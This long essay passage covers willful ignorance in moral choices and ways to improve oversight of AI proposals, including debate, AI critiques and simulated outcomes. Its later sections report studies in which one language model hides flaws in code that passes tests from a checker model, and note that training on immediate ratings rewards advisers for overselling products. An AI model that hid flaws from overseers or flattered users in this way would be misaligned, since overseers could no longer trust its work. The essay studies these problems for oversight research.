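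|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the basic version, choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of them picked B, giving up $1 so that the stranger received $4 more.

In another version, choosers knew only that conflict and agreement were equally likely. Before choosing, they could click a button to see which applied, at no charge. 44% did not click, and 86% of those took option A. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took A.

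Someone who takes A without looking earns $6 and leaves the stranger $3 on average. Someone who looks and then chooses what is better for the stranger earns $5.50 on average and leaves the stranger $5. Looking therefore costs the chooser an average of 50 cents and gives the stranger an average of $2 more, the same one-to-four rate that most people accepted in the basic version. People who accepted that rate when they knew the facts, and cared only about how much each person ended up with, should also have looked.

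Taking A without clicking is not in itself evidence of selfishness, because choosing B without clicking would also leave the stranger $3 on average and would cost the chooser a dollar. But we still need to explain why so many people didn't click the button.

The pattern has held up well. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this experiment. Forty percent of participants avoided easily obtained information about how their choice would affect others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenters supplied it. Linh Vu, the lead author, gives the rates as 39% and 55% in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

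In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of people who avoided the facts ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 of the studies in the meta-analysis, with a median of 44%. Time pressure raises the share. Slightly rewording the question can also change it a lot, and nobody has established why.

### Protecting a self-image, or not bothering

A person who does not care about the stranger has no use for the information and may not bother to get it. A person who cares a little may avoid it because, once she had it, she would have to either give up a dollar or admit to herself that she is selfish. But she knows she chose not to look, so it is unclear why not looking should ease her conscience.

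Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, answer this with a model. The chooser values money, cares to some degree about the stranger's welfare, and wants to think well of herself. She judges herself by her actions, much as an outside observer would. Only thoroughly selfish people knowingly take the $6 at the stranger's expense, so if she did that, she would see herself as very selfish. People who do not look are a more mixed group, so not looking harms her self-image less.

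Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose the chooser values the stranger's extra $4 at 60 cents. Thinking of herself as generous is worth 70 cents to her, thinking of herself as someone who did not look is worth 60, and thinking of herself as someone who knowingly took the money is worth nothing. (In the model, these last values depend on what kinds of people make each choice. Here they are just assumptions.)

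| Situation and choice | Value to her, compared with knowingly taking the money |
|---|---|
| She knows there is a conflict and gives | 0.60 − 1.00 + 0.70 = $0.30 |
| She knows there is a conflict and takes | $0 |
| She can look, does not, and takes A | $0.60 |
| She can look, does so, and gives if there is a conflict | average of $0.30 and $0.70 = $0.50 |

She gives if somebody tells her about the conflict, but if she can choose whether to find out, she prefers not to. She would pay up to 10 cents to stay ignorant.

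Now suppose she valued the stranger's extra $4 at more than the $1 it costs her. Looking would then be worth more than 70 cents on average, so she would look, unless not looking made her feel better about herself than giving did. The people who look away in this example therefore care about the stranger somewhat, but not enough to pay a dollar for the stranger's sake alone. When they know the facts, they pay it because they also want to keep their self-respect.

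Grossman and van der Weele tested the model in two experiments. In one, some participants could reveal the facts before deciding how to split the money, and others only afterwards. The facts could inform the decision only if revealed beforehand, yet more people stayed ignorant when they could look before deciding than when they could look after. In the other experiment, some people paid to stay ignorant. Indifference alone explains neither result, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay for ignorance or to become curious once the choice is over.

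These experiments show that self-protection happens, but not how common it is. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) estimates this from six studies with 6,421 participants. In one condition, the money that would have gone to the chooser went to another stranger instead, so the chooser had no selfishness to hide. Between 41% and 56% of people still did not look, compared with 62% to 73% in the ordinary game. From the difference, Exley and Kessler attribute only 14% to 34% of the avoidance to people protecting their image.

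Much of the rest may not reflect indifference either. In another condition, where both payments went to the chooser, 55% of people did not look, although I calculate from the payoffs that looking would have raised average earnings from 90 cents to $1.05. These people presumably cared about their own money, so not clicking is poor evidence that someone does not care what the click would reveal. When participants in the ordinary game first had to say whether they wanted to look, the share who did not look fell from 65% to 21%.

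tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same people through several versions of the game. Participants split money between themselves and a charity or between two charities. In a third version, one option gave a charity more at no cost to anyone. Each person made every kind of choice once with all the facts visible and once with some of them hidden, over about ten days. About 23% did not look when their own money was at stake. The table divides these people by what they did in the other versions.

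| Behaviour | Share of those who did not look | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looked away only when their own money was at stake, and gave when they knew the facts | 21% | Protecting their self-image |
| Looked away only when their own money was at stake, and took the money either way | About 18% | Indifference, or avoiding guilt |
| Also looked away from a hard choice between two charities, but not from the easy one | 19% | Disliking trade-offs |
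| Looked away every time | 33% | Inattention or lack of interest |
| Other patterns | About 9% | Unclear |

These are inferences from patterns of behaviour, since nobody measured the motives directly. People who dropped out of the study were less generous than those who stayed, so the shares may differ in other groups.

The meta-analysis does not clearly separate the motives. Vu notes that people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information automatically. If only distraction kept people from clicking, she argues, those who clicked would be no more generous than anyone else. But the same gap would appear if selfish people had no use for the information. The researchers also acknowledge in *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, published in Scientific American, that some participants may have failed to click by accident. So the 40% who did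 not look includes people who protected their self-image, people who did not care and people who were not paying attention.

### How the disclosure test classes people who look away

The disclosure test doesn't depend on why a selector hadn't seen an attribute, so we only need to estimate how many of the people who avoided finding out would have chosen differently if told the facts.

Out of 100 people who know the facts, 55 choose generously. Out of 100 people who can decide whether to look, 60 look, and about 37 of those (62%) choose generously. If looking does not itself make people more generous, then of the 40 who did not look, about 18 (45%) would have been generous if someone had told them the facts, and about 22 would have taken the money anyway.

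The data from tho Pesch and colleagues allow a more direct estimate, because each participant faced both situations. About 17% gave when the facts were visible but took the money when they could avoid the facts. Roughly three-quarters of this group had not looked, which is about 12% of all participants and slightly more than half of everyone who did not look. Some of the switching is probably noise, since 3% of participants switched in the opposite direction.

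By either estimate, roughly half of the people who look away would have chosen differently if they had known, so for them the attribute was unperceived. The rest gave the stranger's loss no weight, or too little to outweigh a small gain.

| Selector | When the facts are one click away | When the facts are in front of her | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | Does not look | Changes her choice | Unperceived |
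| Protecting her self-image | Does not look | Changes her choice | Unperceived |
| Indifferent | Has no reason to look | Keeps her choice | Unvalued |

An attribute counts as unperceived both for a manager who misses it through inattention and for one who avoids seeing it to protect her self-image. The first would welcome a summary on the first page, while the second would prefer a setting that hid the attribute. Calling the attribute unperceived does not excuse the second manager. Spiekermann argues that people have an obligation to find out facts when doing so is easy and would help them act better.

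The selector must also have seen the attribute before she can pass or fail the test, so offering her the information is not enough. In the game, the information was free, clear and available in time, but many people who would have acted on it never saw it.

Even that may not be enough. *Partial ignorance*, a review article, proposes that people who cannot avoid inconvenient information limit their exposure to it, look for information that contradicts it, or interpret it in their own favour. *Willful inattention*, by Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues, describes people who pay unusually little attention to facts in plain view because they want to avoid them. A manager who skims the page about the runoff to avoid what it says has not really seen it.

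People can also adjust their idea of what is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes at different rates of pay. Everyone knew the rates were arbitrary. The better-paid partner then divided the pair's total earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterwards, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same situation, and still gave more to the better-paid one. Participants who had not divided their own earnings treated the two strangers equally.

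These people had all the facts, so no further disclosure would have changed their choice, and the test would class the other person's equal claim as something they did not value. But at least some of them seem to have adopted that view because it suited them. Whether they failed to see something depends on whether fairness is something a person can see, which philosophers dispute.

### Hume's defence of the line

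David Hume gives the classic reason for keeping the two problems apart. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reasoning tells us what is true and what causes what, but that we act only if we also want something. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote. A want can rest on a mistake. If I want a fruit because I think it tastes good, I stop wanting it when you convince me that it doesn't. But if I have made no mistake about the facts, no further fact shows that my wants are unreasonable.

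The cracking is like the fruit example. The manager wants the coating because she thinks it will last, so learning how durable it really is would change her mind. With the runoff, though, she can agree with the villagers about how much of the compound reaches the stream and how many people it makes ill, and still ask why that should matter to her. Another fact will change her mind only if it bears on something she already cares about, such as her reputation or her own children. The argument is strong because it is easy to find two people who agree about all the consequences of a decision and still choose differently.

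Hume thought that we catch feelings from one another through sympathy, more easily from people close to us than from strangers, so he did not conclude that people are usually indifferent. Learning about a harm often changes what people do because they already care about that kind of harm. In Exley and Kessler's experiments, 92% of people picked the option that was better for someone else when they knew which one it was and it cost nobody anything. Someone who didn't care at all would pick at random and be right half the time, so at most about 16% of them were entirely indifferent. In the ordinary game, about a third of people still took the money when they knew that it would cost the stranger four times as much as they gained. Caring a little seems to be much more common than not caring at all, at least towards a single stranger in a small experiment.

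### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers define what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew more. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

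If we extend this to the manager, her indifference starts to look like ignorance. She has read that the runoff harms a village, but she has never sat with anyone it made ill, so she may have no real sense of what that harm means. Richard Brandt, who defended a similar view in 1979, proposed testing desires by repeatedly and vividly confronting them with the relevant facts. Indifference that disappeared under this test would have been a kind of mistake.

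Railton's account does not go that far, because it concerns the person's own good. Full information might show the manager that she would be happier if she helped the village, or that she would not. Railton's separate standard for what is morally right counts everybody's interests, but he allows that somebody might have no reason to follow it.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed self may not make sense. To know what several possible lives would be like, a person would have to know each one from the inside. Some experiences are open only to people with a certain character, and taking on that character may rule out other experiences. If gaining all this knowledge turned her into somebody else, the original person could reasonably ask why the new person's wishes should determine what is good for her.

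Vividness is also hard to define. David Velleman argued in 1988 that we can represent the same facts in different ways, that each way may move us differently, and that there may be no single correct one. A film about the village and a film about the jobs at the factory could both be accurate, but they would move the manager toward different decisions.

The disclosure test has a milder form of this problem, since it requires somebody to show the attribute "clearly". If we allowed any amount of vividness, we could keep making the display more vivid until the manager gave in, and then claim she had never properly seen the harm. Almost no attribute would then count as unvalued. It is better to fix the standard in advance. If she can use the figures correctly and knows whom they describe, she has seen the attribute, even if a month in the village would make her care about it.

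### The consistent Caligula

A person who knows everything and wants others to suffer is a harder case for anyone who hopes that knowledge leads to concern. Allan Gibbard imagined such a person in 1999 in response to Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people. Gibbard's example is an idealized version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his goals are fully coherent, and he reasons without error.

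This description contains no contradiction, so knowledge and consistency cannot guarantee concern for others. Gibbard thinks moral judgments express plans for how to live, so he can condemn Caligula without claiming that Caligula has overlooked a fact. Sharon Street, who argues that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks he seems so strange partly because no real human being is like him. Other people would still have every reason to stop him.

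In the formula *b* = *a* × *v*, Caligula's *a* is 1 and his *v* is negative. Better information about the village would only help him harm it more.

The example proves that someone could fail the disclosure test however much he knew, but not how many such people there are. A defender of Railton can reply that ordinary indifference is nothing like Caligula's and might well fade with better understanding. That may be true of many people, and roughly half of those who looked away in the experiments would have chosen generously if they had simply been given the facts. But when someone is told everything and still does not act, we cannot assume that she lacks some further knowledge.

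### When seeing already includes caring

Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, rejected the idea that we first register neutral facts and then decide whether to care. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law common and juvenile, but always behaves perfectly towards her. Over time, the mother suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see the young woman as simple and youthful. She has learned no new facts and her behaviour has not changed, but she now sees her daughter-in-law more justly.

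"I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote. She thought that most of the moral work happens before we choose, in how patiently and fairly we pay attention, and that seeing another person properly is already a way of caring about them.

John McDowell developed a related view in the late 1970s. On his account, a kind person who notices that somebody needs help sees the need itself as a reason to act, rather than adding a desire to a neutral observation. Competing attractions may not even strike her as reasons, and somebody who feels no pull at all does not fully share her view of the situation. McDowell's best argument is that someone who did not share the concern behind a word such as "cruel" could not work out how to apply it to new cases, because the things we call cruel have no neutral feature in common. So we may not be able to separate what the kind person sees into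 a list of plain facts and a feeling about them.

The obvious objection is that a skilled torturer knows exactly what will frighten his victim, and a swindler may notice loneliness faster than a friend does. McDowell can answer that the torturer and the swindler see the fear or the loneliness but not the reason to relieve it. That answer is consistent, but we then need another word for what the torturer and the friend both grasp, and a comprehension check can test for that shared grasp.

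Murdoch's view matters in practice because people tend to notice what they care about, so *a* in the formula may depend on *v*. The generous participants in Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis were more likely to look. A manager who cares about the village asks about the stream before anyone shows her a report, and notices when a test is missing. The two factors still affect the choice separately, but greater concern may also improve her perception, and she may stop asking if she no longer cares.

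Her example also shows a limit of the disclosure test. The mother treated her daughter-in-law just as well before she came to see her fairly, so a test based on choices would not detect the change. This limit is serious if we want to know whether someone is a good person, but it matters less if we want to know which coating will end up on the tanks.

### Using a line that some cases cross

Suppose the manager understands the illness figures, has time to think and still picks the coating that harms the village. Hume would say she lacks a feeling. Murdoch would say she has not looked at the villagers carefully enough, and a follower of Brandt might suggest showing her the harm more vividly. They disagree about whether her failure is a kind of blindness, and perhaps about whether argument could change her. But none of them thinks another accurate table would be enough, so a designer who has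 already shown her the facts can stop adding figures.

If her choice does change, she must already have had some motive to act on the information, perhaps concern for the village or for her self-image. Concern for her self-image is less reliable, because it stops affecting her choice if she can avoid the page next time. A designer therefore needs to compare what she does when the facts are on the page with what she does when she has to ask for them. A large difference would show that offering the information is not enough, but it would not show whether she is inattentive or deliberately avoiding it.

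None of these experiments involved choosing among an AI system's proposals, so people might avoid information more or less often in that setting. But an AI system makes it easier to avoid knowing. Participants in Dana and colleagues' experiment stayed ignorant by not pressing a button each time they chose. A manager who asks an AI system to report only on cost and durability avoids learning about the runoff from all 200 coatings at once, and she may never think of it as a decision. An observer who later finds nothing about the stream in the reports will need to know whether the system could have assessed the runoff and who decided that it shouldn't.

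## Which remedies help when the selector cannot see?

Suppose the factory manager would reject her coating if she knew it will crack after ten years. The right remedy depends on why she doesn't know. A longer durability test helps if nobody has measured the cracking, but it wastes money if the answer is already in a report she cannot understand. In the formula *b* = *a* × *v*, all the remedies below change only her perception, *a*.

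| Why she cannot see the cracking | Remedy | How it raises *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it | Tests | They produce evidence where there was none |
| The evidence is too complex | Critiques, debate or splitting the task | They direct her attention to the parts that matter |
| It will appear after she chooses | Delayed or simulated outcomes | They put the result in front of her before she judges |
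| The supplier hides it | An independent check | It adds evidence that the supplier does not control |
| Nobody can show it | Declining to choose | It leaves only the choices where *a* is already high |

### Testing what nobody has recorded

In Gabaix's model of noisy measurement, a selector can raise *a* by repeating a test. If one test gives *a* = 0.5, averaging four tests with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises *a* to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. But repeating the manager's two-year test leaves *a* at 0, because the test is too short to show the cracking.

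AI systems can cheaply do some of the testing that a large pool needs. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes AI models that check video ads for mistakes, such as a product that looks wrong, while people make the final decision. When reviewers could see the AI findings, a majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked it as wrong in 26% of the same scenes on average. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because one is based on majority verdicts and the other is an average. A typical review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them. Reviewers could also accept an AI finding with one click, so some of the extra marks may be false alarms that they approved.

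### Making complex evidence easier to judge

An AI system can also write a critique of a proposal. The manager then only has to check each objection, which is usually easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but sometimes described problems that did not exist. Reviewers who read the same critique may also come to think alike. In a four-person trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), participants who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the critique made the four ratings more alike, they provide less evidence than four independent ratings would.

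In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with non-expert judges on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the sessions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

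Guessing would give 50%, so the judges were still wrong about two times in five after a debate. The debate group also happened to start about ten points below the other group and finished only about nine points above it. Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

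Splitting a task lets people concentrate on the parts that the AI system judges worst. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. An AI model scored all ten, and a rule chose three for people to judge. The rule favours aspects that affect the final verdict and on which the AI's scores are poor predictors of people's. If the AI always rates clarity two points higher than people do, a person adds little by checking it, because the AI's score still predicts theirs. The method was tested on 3,408 conference papers by predicting the reviewers' average score. Predictions from the three human judgments and the AI's scores had an average error within 0.013 of that of predictions from human judgments on all ten aspects.

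Tan and colleagues did not run a live test with people, however. They used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, and they expect this to make their errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The method also treats human judgments as correct, so it cannot reveal a flaw that all the reviewers missed.

### Showing outcomes that come too late

Users usually rate an AI adviser as soon as the conversation ends, before they know how the advice turned out. Training on such ratings rewards an adviser for raising users' hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects the rating only after a language model has simulated what happens when the user acts on the advice. The simulation can leave out what the adviser said, so the adviser gains nothing by describing a product too favourably.

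Researchers tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and learned after buying whether the product met it. A purchase was worth −1 if the product failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met it cheaply. Buying nothing was worth 0.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
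|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart when they received the advice. The remedy worked by improving the ratings used in training, and the trained system then gave better advice. Lang and Forré's belief modelling similarly aims to correct ratings for what evaluators failed to see. Another language model supplied the ratings during training, and whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate. A simulation of the coating would include the sixty-year residue only if the underlying model could predict it.

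### Checking what a supplier hides

If the supplier knows about a flaw and leaves it out of the report, reading the report more carefully barely raises *a*. The manager needs evidence from someone the supplier does not control, such as a laboratory she chooses and pays.

With AI systems, the supplier may be more capable than the checker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one language model hide a flaw in a computer program and another look for it. The flawed program had to pass its ordinary tests but give a wrong answer on one input the hider chose. Engels and colleagues rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, and estimated how often a chain of trusted AI systems would successfully oversee a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first checker. The estimates were 10.0% for hidden flaws and 51.7% for debates, and both fell as the overseen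 system became stronger.

These figures may be too pessimistic for human checkers, because the hidden flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Stronger models were also more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at disguising it. But a checker with the same training data as the supplier may share its blind spots, so a second AI system is not automatically an independent check.

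### Declining to choose

When nobody can show the selector what she needs to know, she can refuse to pick. Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate, 61.3% of judgments were right. Confidence was at least 85 in 27.6% of judgments, and 75.0% of those were right. The rest were right about 56% of the time, and somebody would still have to decide those cases or leave things as they were.

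Leaving things as they are can also cause harm. If the manager rejects all 200 coatings, she keeps the one already on her tanks, which may leave a residue too. Declining works only if confident people are right more often, and what makes people confident can mislead them.

### Does simple help make people reliable evaluators?

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that people had cross-examined the model and found its mistakes. If so, ordinary conversation would be enough for people to oversee a system that knows more than they do.

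Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and looked at how long the conversations were. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.52 messages, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.60. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages. A repeat of the study with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in a separate task about long stories, where people had too little time to read the text and could rarely know the answer themselves.

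Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This could produce a good result without any oversight. In an invented example, the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20, including ten that the model gets wrong. Together they get 80 right, although the person has found no flaws in the model's reasoning. A better model that also knows those ten answers would get 80 right by itself, and the person would add nothing. The transcripts cannot prove this explanation, because people may talk longer about harder questions.

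Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have chosen the right one from their own knowledge.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

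| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who talked to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |

The difference between 73% and 75% was not statistically significant, but people who only talked to the model did significantly worse than the model did alone. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the arguments helped when the model's answer was wrong. It also examines the 72 cases in which people got the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In 20 others, the model switched to the right answer. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

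In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

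The list did not help. People who received it got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

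The list may have failed partly because it was poor. Experts judged that, on the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave, people with the list did significantly worse than those without it. The second wave had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers, and the gap disappeared. However, people in the second wave also became more confident in wrong answers.

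Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Their scores varied much more, so seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. This is a guess, because the group had only ten people.

A study that claims to improve oversight should therefore compare its method with accepting the AI's answer every time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical method in which the judge always believes the AI. This would score very well with today's mostly truthful models but involves no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much better an honest AI does than a lying one. If the judge gives the honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying AI's answer 0.6, the advantage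 of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI gives both answers the same probability, so the advantage is 0.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than consulting an advanced model that picked its own answer. The experiments by Carro and colleagues do not fill that gap, because their single adviser argued for whichever answer it was given. But Recchia and colleagues used older models and non-expert judges, and tested only very simple kinds of help. They write that their results are weak evidence about whether more elaborate methods will work.

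### What the remedies assume

All of these methods assume the selector will use what she learns in the interest of the people affected. This is a safe assumption when the harm falls on her, as the cracking does, but it fails for the runoff, which she already sees and ignores. Giving her other information can even leave the villagers worse off, for example if learning about durability leads her to choose a more harmful coating.

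Some of the remedies may never bring up the villagers. A debater who wants to persuade the manager has no reason to mention an illness rate that will not influence her. Tan and colleagues' rule has people check only the aspects that affect the reviewers' verdict, so it would skip any aspect the reviewers ignore. Liang and colleagues simulate what happens to the buyer and then ask whether the buyer is satisfied. These are sensible ways to find what a selector cares about, but they will tend to miss things that don't matter to her.

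### Chlorofluorocarbons

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows what information can achieve when a harm is unknown at first. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the team that developed them for refrigerators in the late 1920s. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. *Instantaneous Clear Sky Radiative Forcings of Halogenated Gases* (2023) notes that CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. CFCs were the better choice by every standard that buyers and makers could apply.

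In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard. Nobody had yet worked out what happened to them higher in the atmosphere. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom and can attack more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, which protect people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

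Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays, which used CFCs to push out the contents, and sales fell sharply before any national ban. One shopper's spray can made no noticeable difference to the ozone layer, so these buyers seem to have given some weight to harm that fell almost entirely on others. Switching was also easy, since they could buy a roll-on deodorant instead, whereas people did not give up refrigerators, which also used CFCs.

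DuPont, the largest CFC maker, called the theory unproven and promised in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. In *A Conversation with George C. Tiao* (2011), the statistician George Tiao recalls that an industry scientist approached him in about 1978 because he wanted academics to study the ozone data. The scientist worried that people would not find the industry's own analysis credible.

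The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway also restricted them. World production fell for a few years but was growing again by the mid-1980s, as manufacturers used more CFCs in foam, air conditioning and electronics cleaning. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed countries to research and left the restrictions to later agreements.

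Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the losses too, but its software had flagged such low readings as possible errors. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic losses. The protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

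In the 13 years before the protocol, information sharply reduced one use of CFCs in a few countries, though it is hard to say how much shoppers would have cut back without the bans. Information did not stop total production from growing again, but it was essential, because no government would have restricted a gas that everybody thought harmless. After 1987, the amount of CFC-11 in the air gradually fell, according to *Modelling atmospheric chemistry and long-range transport of emerging Asian pollutants* (2008), but the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer will take most of this century to disappear. Some of the replacement gases do much less harm to ozone but are greenhouse gases.

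### Leaded petrol

Midgley had already found in 1921, while at General Motors, that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. The makers sold the additive as "Ethyl", a name that left out the lead.

In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the additive in front of reporters and breathing its vapour for a minute. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and sales resumed.

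The case for disclosure was much weaker for leaded petrol than for CFCs, because the makers already knew that lead was poisonous and motorists could read about the deaths. But nobody had established how much the small amounts in exhaust fumes harmed people in the street, and the industry funded most of the research on that question for decades afterwards. Independent research could have informed motorists and governments much earlier. The United States did not finish banning leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

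## Which remedies help when the selector does not care?

More information about the runoff will not stop the factory manager, just as another warning would not have stopped the makers of leaded petrol. Protecting the villagers requires changing something other than what the manager knows.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two standards for an AI system. *Direct alignment* means the system pursues goals consistent with those of its *operator*, the person or organization that runs it, regardless of its effects on others. *Social alignment* means its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

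Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system also makes users more politically polarized. They call this a failure of direct alignment if Mark is dismayed to learn of it, and a failure of social alignment if he finds out and does not change course. The system and its effects are the same in both cases, but the polarization is an unperceived attribute in the first and an unvalued one in the second.

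In direct alignment, the operator works out what she wants and conveys it to the system, which turns it into the right actions. Better engineering can improve each of these steps, but it cannot settle the conflict between the manager's interests and the villagers'.

An operator who cared about everybody as much as herself would remove the problem. But Korinek and Balwit warn that if she were wrong about what other people want, this supposed altruist would become a dictator. Society's preferences can also be unclear. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, any voting rule that always turns everyone's rankings into a consistent group ranking must either let one person decide or break one of a few reasonable conditions. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that an AI system respect the comparisons on which people broadly agree. For example, nearly everyone would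 prefer a harmless coating to one that works equally well but makes people ill, even if they disagree about how much a faint smell matters.

Social alignment depends on somebody taking harm to others into account, not on eliminating every harm. Most societies accept, for example, that a company that makes a better product hurts its competitors. If the manager will not consider the harm, there are four things to change: the proposals she sees, who makes the choice, the consequences she faces for choosing a harmful proposal, or what she values.

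### Changing the pool

An AI system could leave harmful proposals out of the pool. In the simple model used earlier, picking the cheapest of 100 coatings left the villagers 1.25 standard deviations below average. If the system withholds the half of the coatings that are worse for the villagers, the manager still picks the cheapest one she sees, but the villagers end up about 0.46 standard deviations above average. The coating she picks is about 1.64 standard deviations cheaper than average, compared with 2.51 when she sees all 100.

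AI developers publish documents that describe limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect others. The company distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people whose interests it should consider, so Claude should consider the villagers' interests even though they could not give it orders. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

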